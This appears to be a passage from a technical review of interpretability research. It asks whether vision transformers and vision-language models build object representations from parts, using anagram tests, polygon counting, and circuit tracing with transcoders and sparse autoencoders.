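SigLIP and the label-trained ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognised both animals in 56 of the 72 pairs and ViT-B/16 in only 17. The best models scored nearly as well as people who saw each image for three quarters of a second.

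Methods that raise shape bias, including training on stylised images, changed the configural score little or not at all. Across all 86 models, shape bias and the configural score shared about 41% of their variance. The difference between label-trained and caption-trained transformers also makes the shuffling results less surprising. DeiT belongs to the label-trained group that did poorly on anagrams, and a network can classify a photograph by its texture without using the arrangement of its parts.

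Familiarity with paintings and differences in readout could also contribute to the gap. The anagrams resemble paintings, and encoders trained on pictures from the web have probably seen more paintings than a network trained on ImageNet. A network that fails to recognise painted wolves in general would also score low. For the readout, the researchers compared SigLIP's image vectors with text prompts for the categories, while most of the other networks used a classifier for ImageNet's thousand classes.

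High scores rule out reliance on a local signature smaller than a piece, but not reliance on a list of parts. Each piece is a quarter of the image wide, and the cuts don't follow the boundaries of body parts. Strokes from two neighbouring pieces may join to form an ear in one arrangement and part of a trunk in the other. The two images then contain the same pieces but different parts, and a network could tell them apart by listing the parts.

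Doshi and colleagues considered a related objection, that a network might use only the patterns where pieces meet. They cite the low BagNet scores as evidence against it. But a BagNet's largest square is about half as wide as a piece, so the scores show only that very small patterns at the joins are not enough. An ear that spans two pieces, for example, would be too large for a BagNet to detect whole. The researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't directly examine how networks compose objects from parts. At least for caption-trained encoders, it provides stronger support than the earlier tests for the two accounts that require parts to be arranged correctly, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

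### From a score to a layer

None of the scores so far identifies the layer where a network combines the pieces. An answer depends on all the layers, so two networks could answer every anagram identically even if one combines the pieces at layer 4 and the other at layer 11. In a model that answers in text, the combination might even happen in the language model.

One way to locate it is to compute the interaction score inside the network. Let hₗ be the average patch vector after layer l, and wₗ the weights of a "dog" probe trained there. The response is then

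rₗ(x) = wₗ · hₗ(x)

Before the first layer, this interaction is exactly zero if the parts don't overlap. The network has only multiplied the pixels by a matrix and added position vectors, so the whole dog changes the average by the sum of the changes its parts make. Any later interaction must come from the layers in between. Measuring where the interaction starts would still show only when the parts begin to affect each other, and any parts of the image could produce the signal, whether or not the network has separate features for them.

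Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, which divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps or only to patches farther away. The class token could still attend to everything. Restricting attention to near patches lowered the configural score sharply in the middle layers and much less in the early and late ones. Restricting it to far patches made little difference. In the label-trained ViT-B/16, restricting attention to near patches lowered the score less.

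They conclude that interactions beyond two patches are necessary and sufficient for the score. However, the near condition lets a patch attend to at most 13 of the 256 patches, while the far condition allows at least 243. Some of the damage in the near condition may therefore come from having so few patches rather than from their being close. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches at random distances would test this. The number of patches can't easily explain the difference between the two networks, because both received the same kinds of restriction.

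Two patches can also count as "long-range" without being in distant parts of the animal. A piece of the anagram is between four and five patches wide, so patches three steps apart can belong to the same piece.

The other method compares whole images and works for any network. It measures cosine similarity at each layer for three kinds of pairs: the two images of an anagram, two different animals made from different pieces, and two images of the same animal made from different pieces. There were 60 pairs of each kind.

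In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, the anagram pairs, which share the same pieces, were the most similar, so the representation depended mainly on the pieces. Just past the middle of the network, images of the same animal became more similar than images of different animals, and in later layers they became more similar than the anagram pairs. By the end, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, the pieces had the largest effect at every layer, and the animal had only a slight effect at the last one.

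For this encoder and these images, the category therefore begins to outweigh local content in the second half of the encoder. This is consistent with probe accuracy, which also rises with depth. But the cosine similarity compares whole images, so a small "dog" component could be present earlier without changing it much.

### Naming polygons and counting their sides

Polygons have parts that are easy to define and can't be confused with texture. *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,000 images of triangles, squares and regular polygons with up to eight sides, in various colours, sizes and rotations. The models had to name the shape in one question and give the number of its sides in another. The models include LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, and none is newer than early 2025.

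Most models named triangles and squares almost perfectly. On heptagons, GPT-4o scored 92%, Molmo 55% and Qwen2-VL 14%, while the other ten scored below 1%. The language models had learned how many sides each shape has, since all of them answered correctly when given the shape's name as text.

A model that recognises a shape by counting its sides should count them at least as accurately as it names the shape. LLaVA-NeXT named 94% of hexagons correctly but never counted their sides correctly. GPT-4o counted the sides correctly for only 58% of heptagons. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the models recall familiar shapes instead of reasoning about their sides.

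This is evidence against the model identifying shapes by counting sides, at least as a step it can report. The result fits better with recognition by overall form, but the encoder could also use corners or angles that the language model can't express as numbers. LLaVA-1.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving the right number of sides for 90% of hexagons but the right name for 5%. It may just have answered six by default, because it almost never counted the sides of pentagons, heptagons or octagons correctly.

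The encoders seem to contribute to the errors. In LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, 99.1% of a triangle's 20 nearest neighbours were also triangles, while only 41.1% of a heptagon's were heptagons. Chance would be roughly 17% if the six shapes were about equally common, so the encoder separates heptagons from other shapes to some extent, and Rudman and colleagues' term for the encoders, "shape-blind", is too strong. A linear probe might separate heptagons better because it can ignore colour and size, which also affect which images are neighbours.

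Labeling the corners of irregular polygons and referring to the labels in the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy at counting sides from 7% to 93%. The information needed for the task can therefore reach the model. But a model can count labels without detecting any sides, so the improvement doesn't show that it represented the sides before the labels were added.

Results for polygons may not apply to dogs. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work attributes people's perception of such shapes partly to a symbolic "language of geometry", which networks seemed to lack. Recognising a dog may not require such a language.

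### Adding up the components of an image

The interaction score compares a whole with the sum of its parts at the output. *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations* (Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with the vectors inside a vision transformer. The paper uses the wavelet transform, which splits a photograph into a slightly blurred copy and three images that contain only the horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. The four images add up exactly to the original.

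They ran each component through the network separately and combined the four class tokens from the last layer. They then passed the result to the network's own classifier. If the network were additive, a plain sum would work as well as the original photograph. They also tried a weighted sum, with one learned weight for each component that was the same for every photograph. Accuracy was as follows:

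| Network and number of components | Original photograph | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 4 | 79.2% | 13% | 77.5% |
| Large, 4 | 80.9% | 18% | 79.7% |
| Base, 7 | 83% | 0.5% | 51% |
| Large, 7 | 82% | 0.3% | 63% |

Splitting the blurred copy a second time produces the seven components. Purushottamdas and colleagues take the four-component results as evidence that the final representation is approximately compositional.

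The combined vector may be little more than the vector for the blurred copy, which a transformer can probably classify well by itself. In the base network, the blurred copy had a learned weight of 2.02, while the three detail images had weights between −0.18 and 0.43. The study doesn't report the accuracy of the blurred copy alone, so it isn't clear how much the details add. A second split blurs the copy further, which would also explain why accuracy drops with seven components.

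Even a convincing result would not favour any of the four accounts, because wavelet components are not object parts. The blurred copy shows the whole dog, and each detail image shows edges from all over the animal. The same procedure could test the accounts if the components were an ear, a nose and a patch of fur, each on a blank background, and if the researchers repeated it at every layer instead of only the last.

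## Tracing which earlier features produce an object feature

Circuit tracing can show whether a network has separate features for the parts of an image, while an interaction score computed layer by layer can show only where those parts begin to affect each other. A circuit is a set of features together with the connections by which earlier features raise or lower the activation of later ones. If the network builds its dog feature from parts, the circuit behind that feature should contain features for ears and noses, and suppressing them should weaken the dog feature. If the network recognizes dogs by coat or outline, tracing should lead back to a feature for fur texture or for the shape of the whole animal.

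This is the most direct test of composition. It needs both steps because a connection can contribute almost nothing to a dog feature, and the feature can weaken just because an intervention damaged the whole layer.

### Cars and dog heads in InceptionV1

The best-known circuits of this kind come from a convolutional network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the later half of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. It is most active when units in the previous layer detect windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part.

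They could read this arrangement directly from the network's weights. In a convolutional network, the activity of a unit at position p is

a(p) = ReLU(b + Σᵢ Σ_δ wᵢ(δ) · aᵢ(p + δ))

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i in the previous layer and δ is an offset, such as "two positions up". For a filter of 5 by 5 positions, each pair of units has 25 weights, which form a small map. A positive weight means that the earlier unit excites the later one from that offset, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. In the car unit, the map for windows is positive at the top and the map for wheels is positive at the bottom. The weights are the same for every photograph, so the map describes what the unit does in general. (Many of these maps combine two successive filters into one, which ignores a ReLU between them.)

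The car unit fits the account in which parts count only in the right arrangement. If the unit simply counted parts, its weights for wheels would be positive at every offset.

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. One set of units responds to dog heads facing left, and a mirror-image set responds to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other over three layers. Later units take input from both sets and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Head units excite the units for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

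The evidence for the dog circuit is weaker than for simpler circuits. For curve detectors, the same researchers set the weights by hand according to their theory and got units that behaved much like the originals. For dog heads, *Zoom In* only announces a plan to test the theory by editing weights. It also notes that eyes, fur and snouts influence the later head units through routes that bypass the left and right pathways, so it is unknown how much of the response depends on those pathways. A network can contain units that are sensitive to arrangement and still classify scrambled objects, as many convolutional networks do, because the final answer can draw on other units.

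InceptionV1 also shows why tracing from unit to unit soon becomes difficult. The layer after the car unit has no unit for cars alone and spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. If two connected units have five meanings each, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Sparse features are meant to avoid this problem by giving each meaning its own node.

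### Why attention weights can't be read the same way

A vision transformer has no fixed map of offsets. Through one attention head, patch q contributes

α_pq · M h_q

to patch p, where h_q is the vector of patch q and M is a matrix that training has fixed. The attention weight α_pq is different for every image, because the network computes it from the contents of the patches and their positions.

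M therefore shows what the head would copy from an ear patch, but not whether it copies from that patch. The muzzle patch may take a quarter of its input from the ear in one photograph and almost nothing in another. The network could still contain a rule such as "ears above muzzle", but the rule would be spread over the calculation of the attention weights and the position vectors, so it would not appear as a pattern of positive numbers in a grid.

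The feed-forward step causes a second problem, because it is nonlinear and mixes many features in each of its neurons. Transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, deal with this one. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from itself. A transcoder takes the input x of a feed-forward step and learns to predict the step's output:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

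TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where MLP is the original feed-forward step. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream when it is active.

### The edges of an attribution graph

With a transcoder in place of every feed-forward step, researchers can calculate how much one feature contributes to another on a given image. The result is an attribution graph. The edge from source feature s to target feature t is

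A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the virtual weight,

w(s→t) = d_sᵀ J e_t

The matrix J describes how a small change at the source's layer and position reaches the target's through the residual stream and attention. To keep J fixed, the researchers run the image once and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from that run. The network is then linear around this image, and the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, including edges from error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

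In this invented example, the target is a dog feature at the muzzle patch:

| Source feature | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose, same patch | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Ear, another patch | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fur, another patch | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Grass, another patch | 5.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The edges add up to 3.6. According to the graph, removing the ear feature should lower the input to the dog feature by 1.5, or about 42%.

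The ear's virtual weight includes the attention weight from the muzzle patch to the ear patch as a factor. If that attention weight is 0.25, the rest of the path contributes a factor of 2, which gives a virtual weight of 0.5. In a photograph where the attention weight is only 0.05, the virtual weight falls to 0.1 and the edge to 0.3, even though the network's parameters are the same.

The graph therefore shows what moved along the attention weights but not why the muzzle patch attended to the ear, so it can miss a part's contribution. Suppose the ear feature's only role is to make the muzzle patch attend to an eye. Its edge to the dog feature is then zero, yet removing the ear feature in a real run would redirect the attention and weaken the dog feature. Checking the graph's predictions requires interventions in which the network recalculates its attention.

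A graph of this kind also can't show whether the dog feature just adds up parts or requires them to be in the right places. The edges add up in either case, because the researchers have made the network linear. Tracing the same dog after scrambling its parts in the image would be more informative. Some of the edges from the ear and nose should shrink if the arrangement matters, and they should stay about the same if it doesn't.

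### Sea otters, Mars and six fingers in Gemma 3

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* claims to be the first paper to apply this method to a vision-language model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The researchers trained one transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers, with 48 features active at a time. They used 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

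Computing the graph for one simple question took 20 minutes on a single processor. Working out what the features meant took about 20 hours for a graph of roughly 1,000 features, because the researchers had to run the model on thousands of images and passages to find the ones that activate each feature. People then inspected these examples, grouped features that seemed to have the same function and drew the simplified circuit by hand.

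In the finished circuits, features that combined a thing's appearance with its meaning in text emerged only around layer 20. Earlier features mostly belonged to either images or text. Wybitul and colleagues synthesised pictures from words at layer 1 of the same model. The two results may be compatible, because transcoder features describe what a feed-forward step adds, whereas the synthesis experiment needed only a partial match in what the image tokens already contained. One possible exception in the tracing study is an addition problem shown as a picture, for which it reports numeral features in lower layers that may already connect image and meaning.

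Given a photograph of a sea otter, the model activated features for sea lions, for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs, and for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. The study's account of this circuit doesn't mention whiskers or paws. These features are associations with an animal the model has already recognised, at least roughly.

For a picture of Mars, a general planet feature fed more specific features, which led to one that combined the planet's appearance with the word "Mars". This sequence goes from a broad category to a narrow one and doesn't involve parts. When the researchers suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and activated features from a picture of Earth, the later features and the output changed to Earth. This is causal evidence for the circuit, but it comes from a few examples that the researchers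 judged by eye. They also made the changes in the version of the model with transcoders, not in the original.

The case most relevant to parts and wholes is one in which the model was shown a hand with six fingers and said there were five. The trace contained no feature for six objects, but a visual feature for hands led to features for the number five. The model apparently inferred the number of parts from the whole, much as other models can name a hexagon but can't count its sides. In this task, that is the reverse of the order the part-based account predicts for recognition, although the trace does not show how the encoder recognised the hand.

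The feature labels may be inaccurate. The researchers added 30 more photographs of sea otters to their examples, which they say made the features in the sea-otter graph easier to interpret. But a feature for whiskers or wet fur would also be active throughout a set of sea-otter photographs, and could easily be labeled "sea otter". The researchers also used maps of the encoder's attention to decide what an image token was about, and they acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

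The graph starts at the image tokens, after the vision encoder has finished. If the encoder has already combined ears and a nose into a dog, the dog signal is part of a starting node, and the trace can't show how it arose.

### Checking whether the traced patches matter

A second transcoder study of the same model tested whether traces lead back to relevant parts of the picture. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, gave each image patch a score for its contribution to a word in a caption. The score adds up, over layers l and features i,

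fᵢ · (dᵢ · ∇y)

where fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ its decoder vector and ∇y the gradient of the word's output score. They then removed the ten patches with the highest scores and measured how far the word's probability fell.

Patches chosen with transcoders caused larger drops than patches chosen with sparse autoencoders. A difference in accuracy can't explain this, because the two kinds of network reproduced their targets almost equally well, with 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained. But the evidence is mainly example images, and the researchers call their samples relatively small.

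As a control, they paired photographs with questions that can be answered without them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches barely changed the answer's probability, and the traced graphs had few connections from the image to the answer. The small number of connections is the more useful result, because removing any choice of patches would have little effect when the answer doesn't depend on the picture.

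Even a perfectly accurate patch score would not establish whether the model builds a concept from parts. If removing the patch over a dog's ear makes the word "dog" less likely, the patch may have contributed either an ear feature or a dog signal that attention had copied there.

Damianos and colleagues also found that, of 40,960 features in a layer, only four were active for a single word, and about half were active for between 21 and 100 words. A good dog feature should respond to "puppy" and "terrier" as well as "dog", so one word per feature is too strict a standard. But a feature that is active for 60 words may well have several meanings, in which case an edge from it has the same ambiguity as a weight between two of InceptionV1's mixed units.

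They also tried to use the graph's shape to predict whether an answer was a hallucination. On 150 answers, a classifier ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 68% of the time, compared with 55% for random guesses drawn from the class proportions. Hallucinated answers depended more on nearby tokens and drew on fewer features. The differences are small and don't show which visual feature went wrong.

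### How CLIP's layers contribute to its summary

Work on CLIP's own encoder comes closer to where parts would combine. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a different kind of transcoder on two 12-layer CLIP encoders. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

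ŷⱼ = Σ_{i≤j} zᵢ W(i→j)

where zᵢ holds the sparse features at layer i and ŷⱼ is the reconstructed output at layer j. The share that layer i contributes is

C(i→j) = ⟨zᵢ W(i→j), ŷⱼ⟩ / ‖ŷⱼ‖²

averaged over positions and images. For a given position, the shares of all source layers add up to 1, and a negative share means that a layer works against the rest.

At patch positions, most of each layer's output came from features of the same layer. At the class token, contributions were spread over many layers, and some early layers contributed as much as the last. One would expect this if patches refine local information step by step while the class token collects results from several depths.

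The shares don't show where information originated, though. Layer-9 features are computed from the residual stream, which already contains what layers 1 to 8 added. A layer-9 dog feature could depend entirely on a layer-5 ear feature, and the transcoder would still assign the dog feature's contribution to layer 9.

To test the shares, the researchers changed only the final layer's feed-forward output. They rebuilt it from all source layers, from all but the most important one, or from the top four alone, choosing the layers separately for each image. With the smaller of the two input grids, CLIP's accuracy was as follows:

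| Dataset | All source layers | Top layer removed | Top four only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 80.5% | 74.9% | 80.6% |
| COCO | 43.3% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 59.7% | 60.0% |

Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that a few layers dominate the final representation, but only their ImageNet-100 results clearly support this. On COCO, accuracy hardly changed whether they removed the most important layer or kept only the top four, although removing the layer shifted the output probabilities about ten times as much. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the top four was barely better than removing the most important one.

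The other eight layers all ran normally, and their outputs were still in the residual stream when the last feed-forward step added its own, so the result doesn't show that CLIP could work without them. A useful comparison would be the accuracy with that last output removed entirely.

The transcoders were also less reliable for the patches, where part features would most likely be. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed at about 81% when transcoders replaced the feed-forward steps at every layer for the class token alone, but fell to 68.9% when they did so for the patches as well, because errors from early layers accumulated. The method kept the original network's attention, so it doesn't trace how information about an ear in one patch reaches a patch containing a nose.

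### A freight car with wheels, a container and graffiti

The closest match to the part-based prediction in a vision transformer comes from a study that used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extracts features from the residual stream at every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a label-trained transformer. People labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. One feature in layer 5 of the label-trained transformer responded to the foreheads of various animals. The part-based account requires this kind of part feature, shared across species.

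To connect the layers, the researchers estimate the importance of the edge from feature u to feature d as

I(u→d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score of the predicted class and u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. This approximates how much the class score would change if u returned to its usual level and only its effect through d counted. Starting from the last layer, they keep the k most important features in each layer.

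For a photograph of a freight car, tracing back from the label-trained network's "freight car" feature in layer 10 led mainly to three features in layer 9, for wheels, containers and graffiti. The researchers take this to mean that the network builds its predictions from parts of objects. Graffiti is not a part of a freight car, but it often covers freight cars in ImageNet, and the network evidently learned to use it as a cue.

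They then removed the graffiti feature and similarly misleading features for other classes. The network became better at telling real members of a class from pictures that contained only the misleading feature. Its average score on this test rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. So the graffiti feature influences the answer. The experiment didn't measure how much the "freight car" feature weakens without the wheel feature, as a test of parts would have to.

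Another circuit, for a Granny Smith apple, had features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6, and round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appeared in layer 9. The network seems to combine colour and shape here, which are both properties of the whole apple.

The study also measured in all three networks whether removing a circuit's features at one layer lowers the circuit's features at later layers. It did this for 1,500 ImageNet photographs and summarised the results over circuits of different sizes. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that the circuit alone preserves:

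| | Label-trained | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Fall in later features, traced circuit | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Fall in later features, random circuit | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

In CLIP, the traced connections have real effects, larger than those of randomly chosen connections, but these effects need not come from combining parts. The researchers found that features joined by strong edges often point in nearly the same direction, so many of these pairs are probably one feature that persists from layer to layer. For example, removing "Granny Smith" at layer 9 lowers "Granny Smith" at layer 10 because the residual stream would have carried it there. Measuring composition would require leaving out such pairs and averaging only over edges from part features to object features.

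The method also averages each feature over all patches. This keeps the circuits small enough for people to interpret, but it discards the positions of the parts. A wheel under the container and a wheel above it would have the same average, so these circuits can't show whether an object feature just adds up its parts wherever they appear or depends on their arrangement, as InceptionV1's car unit does.

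### From fire to "angry"

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) study how an encoder recognises an abstract concept such as "angry", which has no appearance of its own. They hypothesise that the encoder relies on concrete things that stand for the concept, such as fire or an upset face. Their method combines transcoders, CLIP and DINO encoders, and interventions.

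Ding and colleagues collected 269,610 simple icons for 1,355 abstract concepts. They had GPT-5-nano list what was visible in each icon, then labelled each transcoder feature with the visible things its activity correlated with. In the resulting circuits, colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects came before the abstract concept. The circuits followed a different route for icons that contained the concept's written name. They report that interventions confirm that the intermediate features contribute to the result.

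This is a kind of composition, since the encoder seems to get from visible objects to a concept that isn't directly visible. But it starts from objects, while the question about dogs is how the encoder arrives at an object. The researchers deliberately excluded concepts as concrete as "dog", so an object such as a face is an intermediate step here and not the target.

Their labels for the intermediate steps may also be wrong. A feature can be labeled "fire" only if the icon contains fire, but a feature for jagged orange shapes would correlate with fire almost as well as a true fire feature. The transcoders kept 1,024 features active at a time, compared with 48 and 64 in the two Gemma studies, so each circuit is selected from many candidates.

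Ding and colleagues rank features by passing credit backwards from the answer. Each feature divides its credit among the earlier features in proportion to their positive edges. In the invented dog example, the positive edges are 1.8, 1.5 and 0.8, so the nose would receive 44% of the dog feature's credit, the ear 37% and the fur 20%. The ranking leaves out negative edges, such as the one from the grass, so it would also miss the mutual inhibition between left-facing and right-facing heads in InceptionV1.

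### Circuits without named parts, and a leg next to a foot

Other methods find circuits in vision transformers without identifying what the intermediate steps represent. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska et al., 2026) treats attention heads and feed-forward steps as the nodes. The method erases the object from a photograph, fills the gap with plausible background and uses activation patching on single connections to find those that carry information about the class. This tests connections directly, including those through attention. But a single node, such as head 4 of layer 11, may transmit signals for ears, fur and the whole dog at once, so the circuit can show which connections matter without showing which features they carry.

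*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) uses single neurons as nodes and labels them by the image regions that activate them. In transformers, it tests its circuits by removing them and measuring the loss of accuracy rather than the drop in the class score, which the network's rescaling steps can hide. Removing an entire circuit shows that the circuit matters to the answer, but it can't show that one neuron in the circuit depends on another, because it removes the object neurons and the part neurons together.

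Joseph points to a possible link between two neurons in a small CLIP model. A neuron in layer 5 responds strongly to legs, and its activity appears to correlate with that of a foot neuron in layer 6. Nobody has reported testing whether suppressing the leg neuron makes the foot neuron less active. Photographs with feet usually show legs too, so the two neurons would correlate even if they weren't connected. Any connection would run from the larger part to the smaller, perhaps because a foot is easier to recognise at the end of a leg. Joseph lists the full cat and dog circuit as an open problem.

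### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have traced a whole-object feature to part features inside a vision-language model's encoder and then removed those part features to see whether the object feature weakens. The freight-car circuit has named parts, but it comes from a network trained on labels. The CLIP measurements in the same study include removing features, but they don't separate parts from other features. The Gemma 3 studies trace features and intervene on them, but only in the language model.

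Existing tools seem sufficient to test whether an ear feature helps produce a dog feature. The ear feature would have to respond to the ears of cats and rabbits as well as dogs, because a feature for dogs' ears alone may already encode the category. Researchers would suppress it in one layer, let the network recalculate its attention, and measure the dog feature in the next few layers. As a comparison, they would suppress other, equally strong features in the same patches. If the dog feature stayed the same, they would still have to check whether nose and fur features had compensated for the missing ear, as question tokens can compensate for a blocked route from the image.

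### Which ear belongs to which nose

In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, a network that only counts parts can count the cat's ears toward the dog. To combine parts by their arrangement, a network has to match the dog's nose with the dog's own ears, which researchers call object binding. InceptionV1 partly solves this with fixed offsets, because an ear just above a nose usually belongs to the same head. A transformer can attend to any patch, so it needs some other indication of which patches belong to the same object.

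The probes in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* grouped patches by individual object in the middle layers, which suggests that the information needed for a structured combination of parts is present at about the right depth. This doesn't show that the network uses that information to combine parts.

If the network does use it, this would probably show up in the attention weights, with the muzzle patch attending more to ears on the same animal. Attribution graphs hold those weights fixed, so they could show that information from the correct ear reached the muzzle patch, but not why it came from that ear rather than the cat's.

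To test whether the network combines parts belonging to the same object or tallies parts over the whole image, researchers could take a photograph of two dogs, suppress the ear feature in the patches over one dog, and measure the dog feature at both muzzles. The dog feature should weaken mainly at that dog's muzzle if the network combines parts of the same object, and at both muzzles if it tallies them over the whole image.
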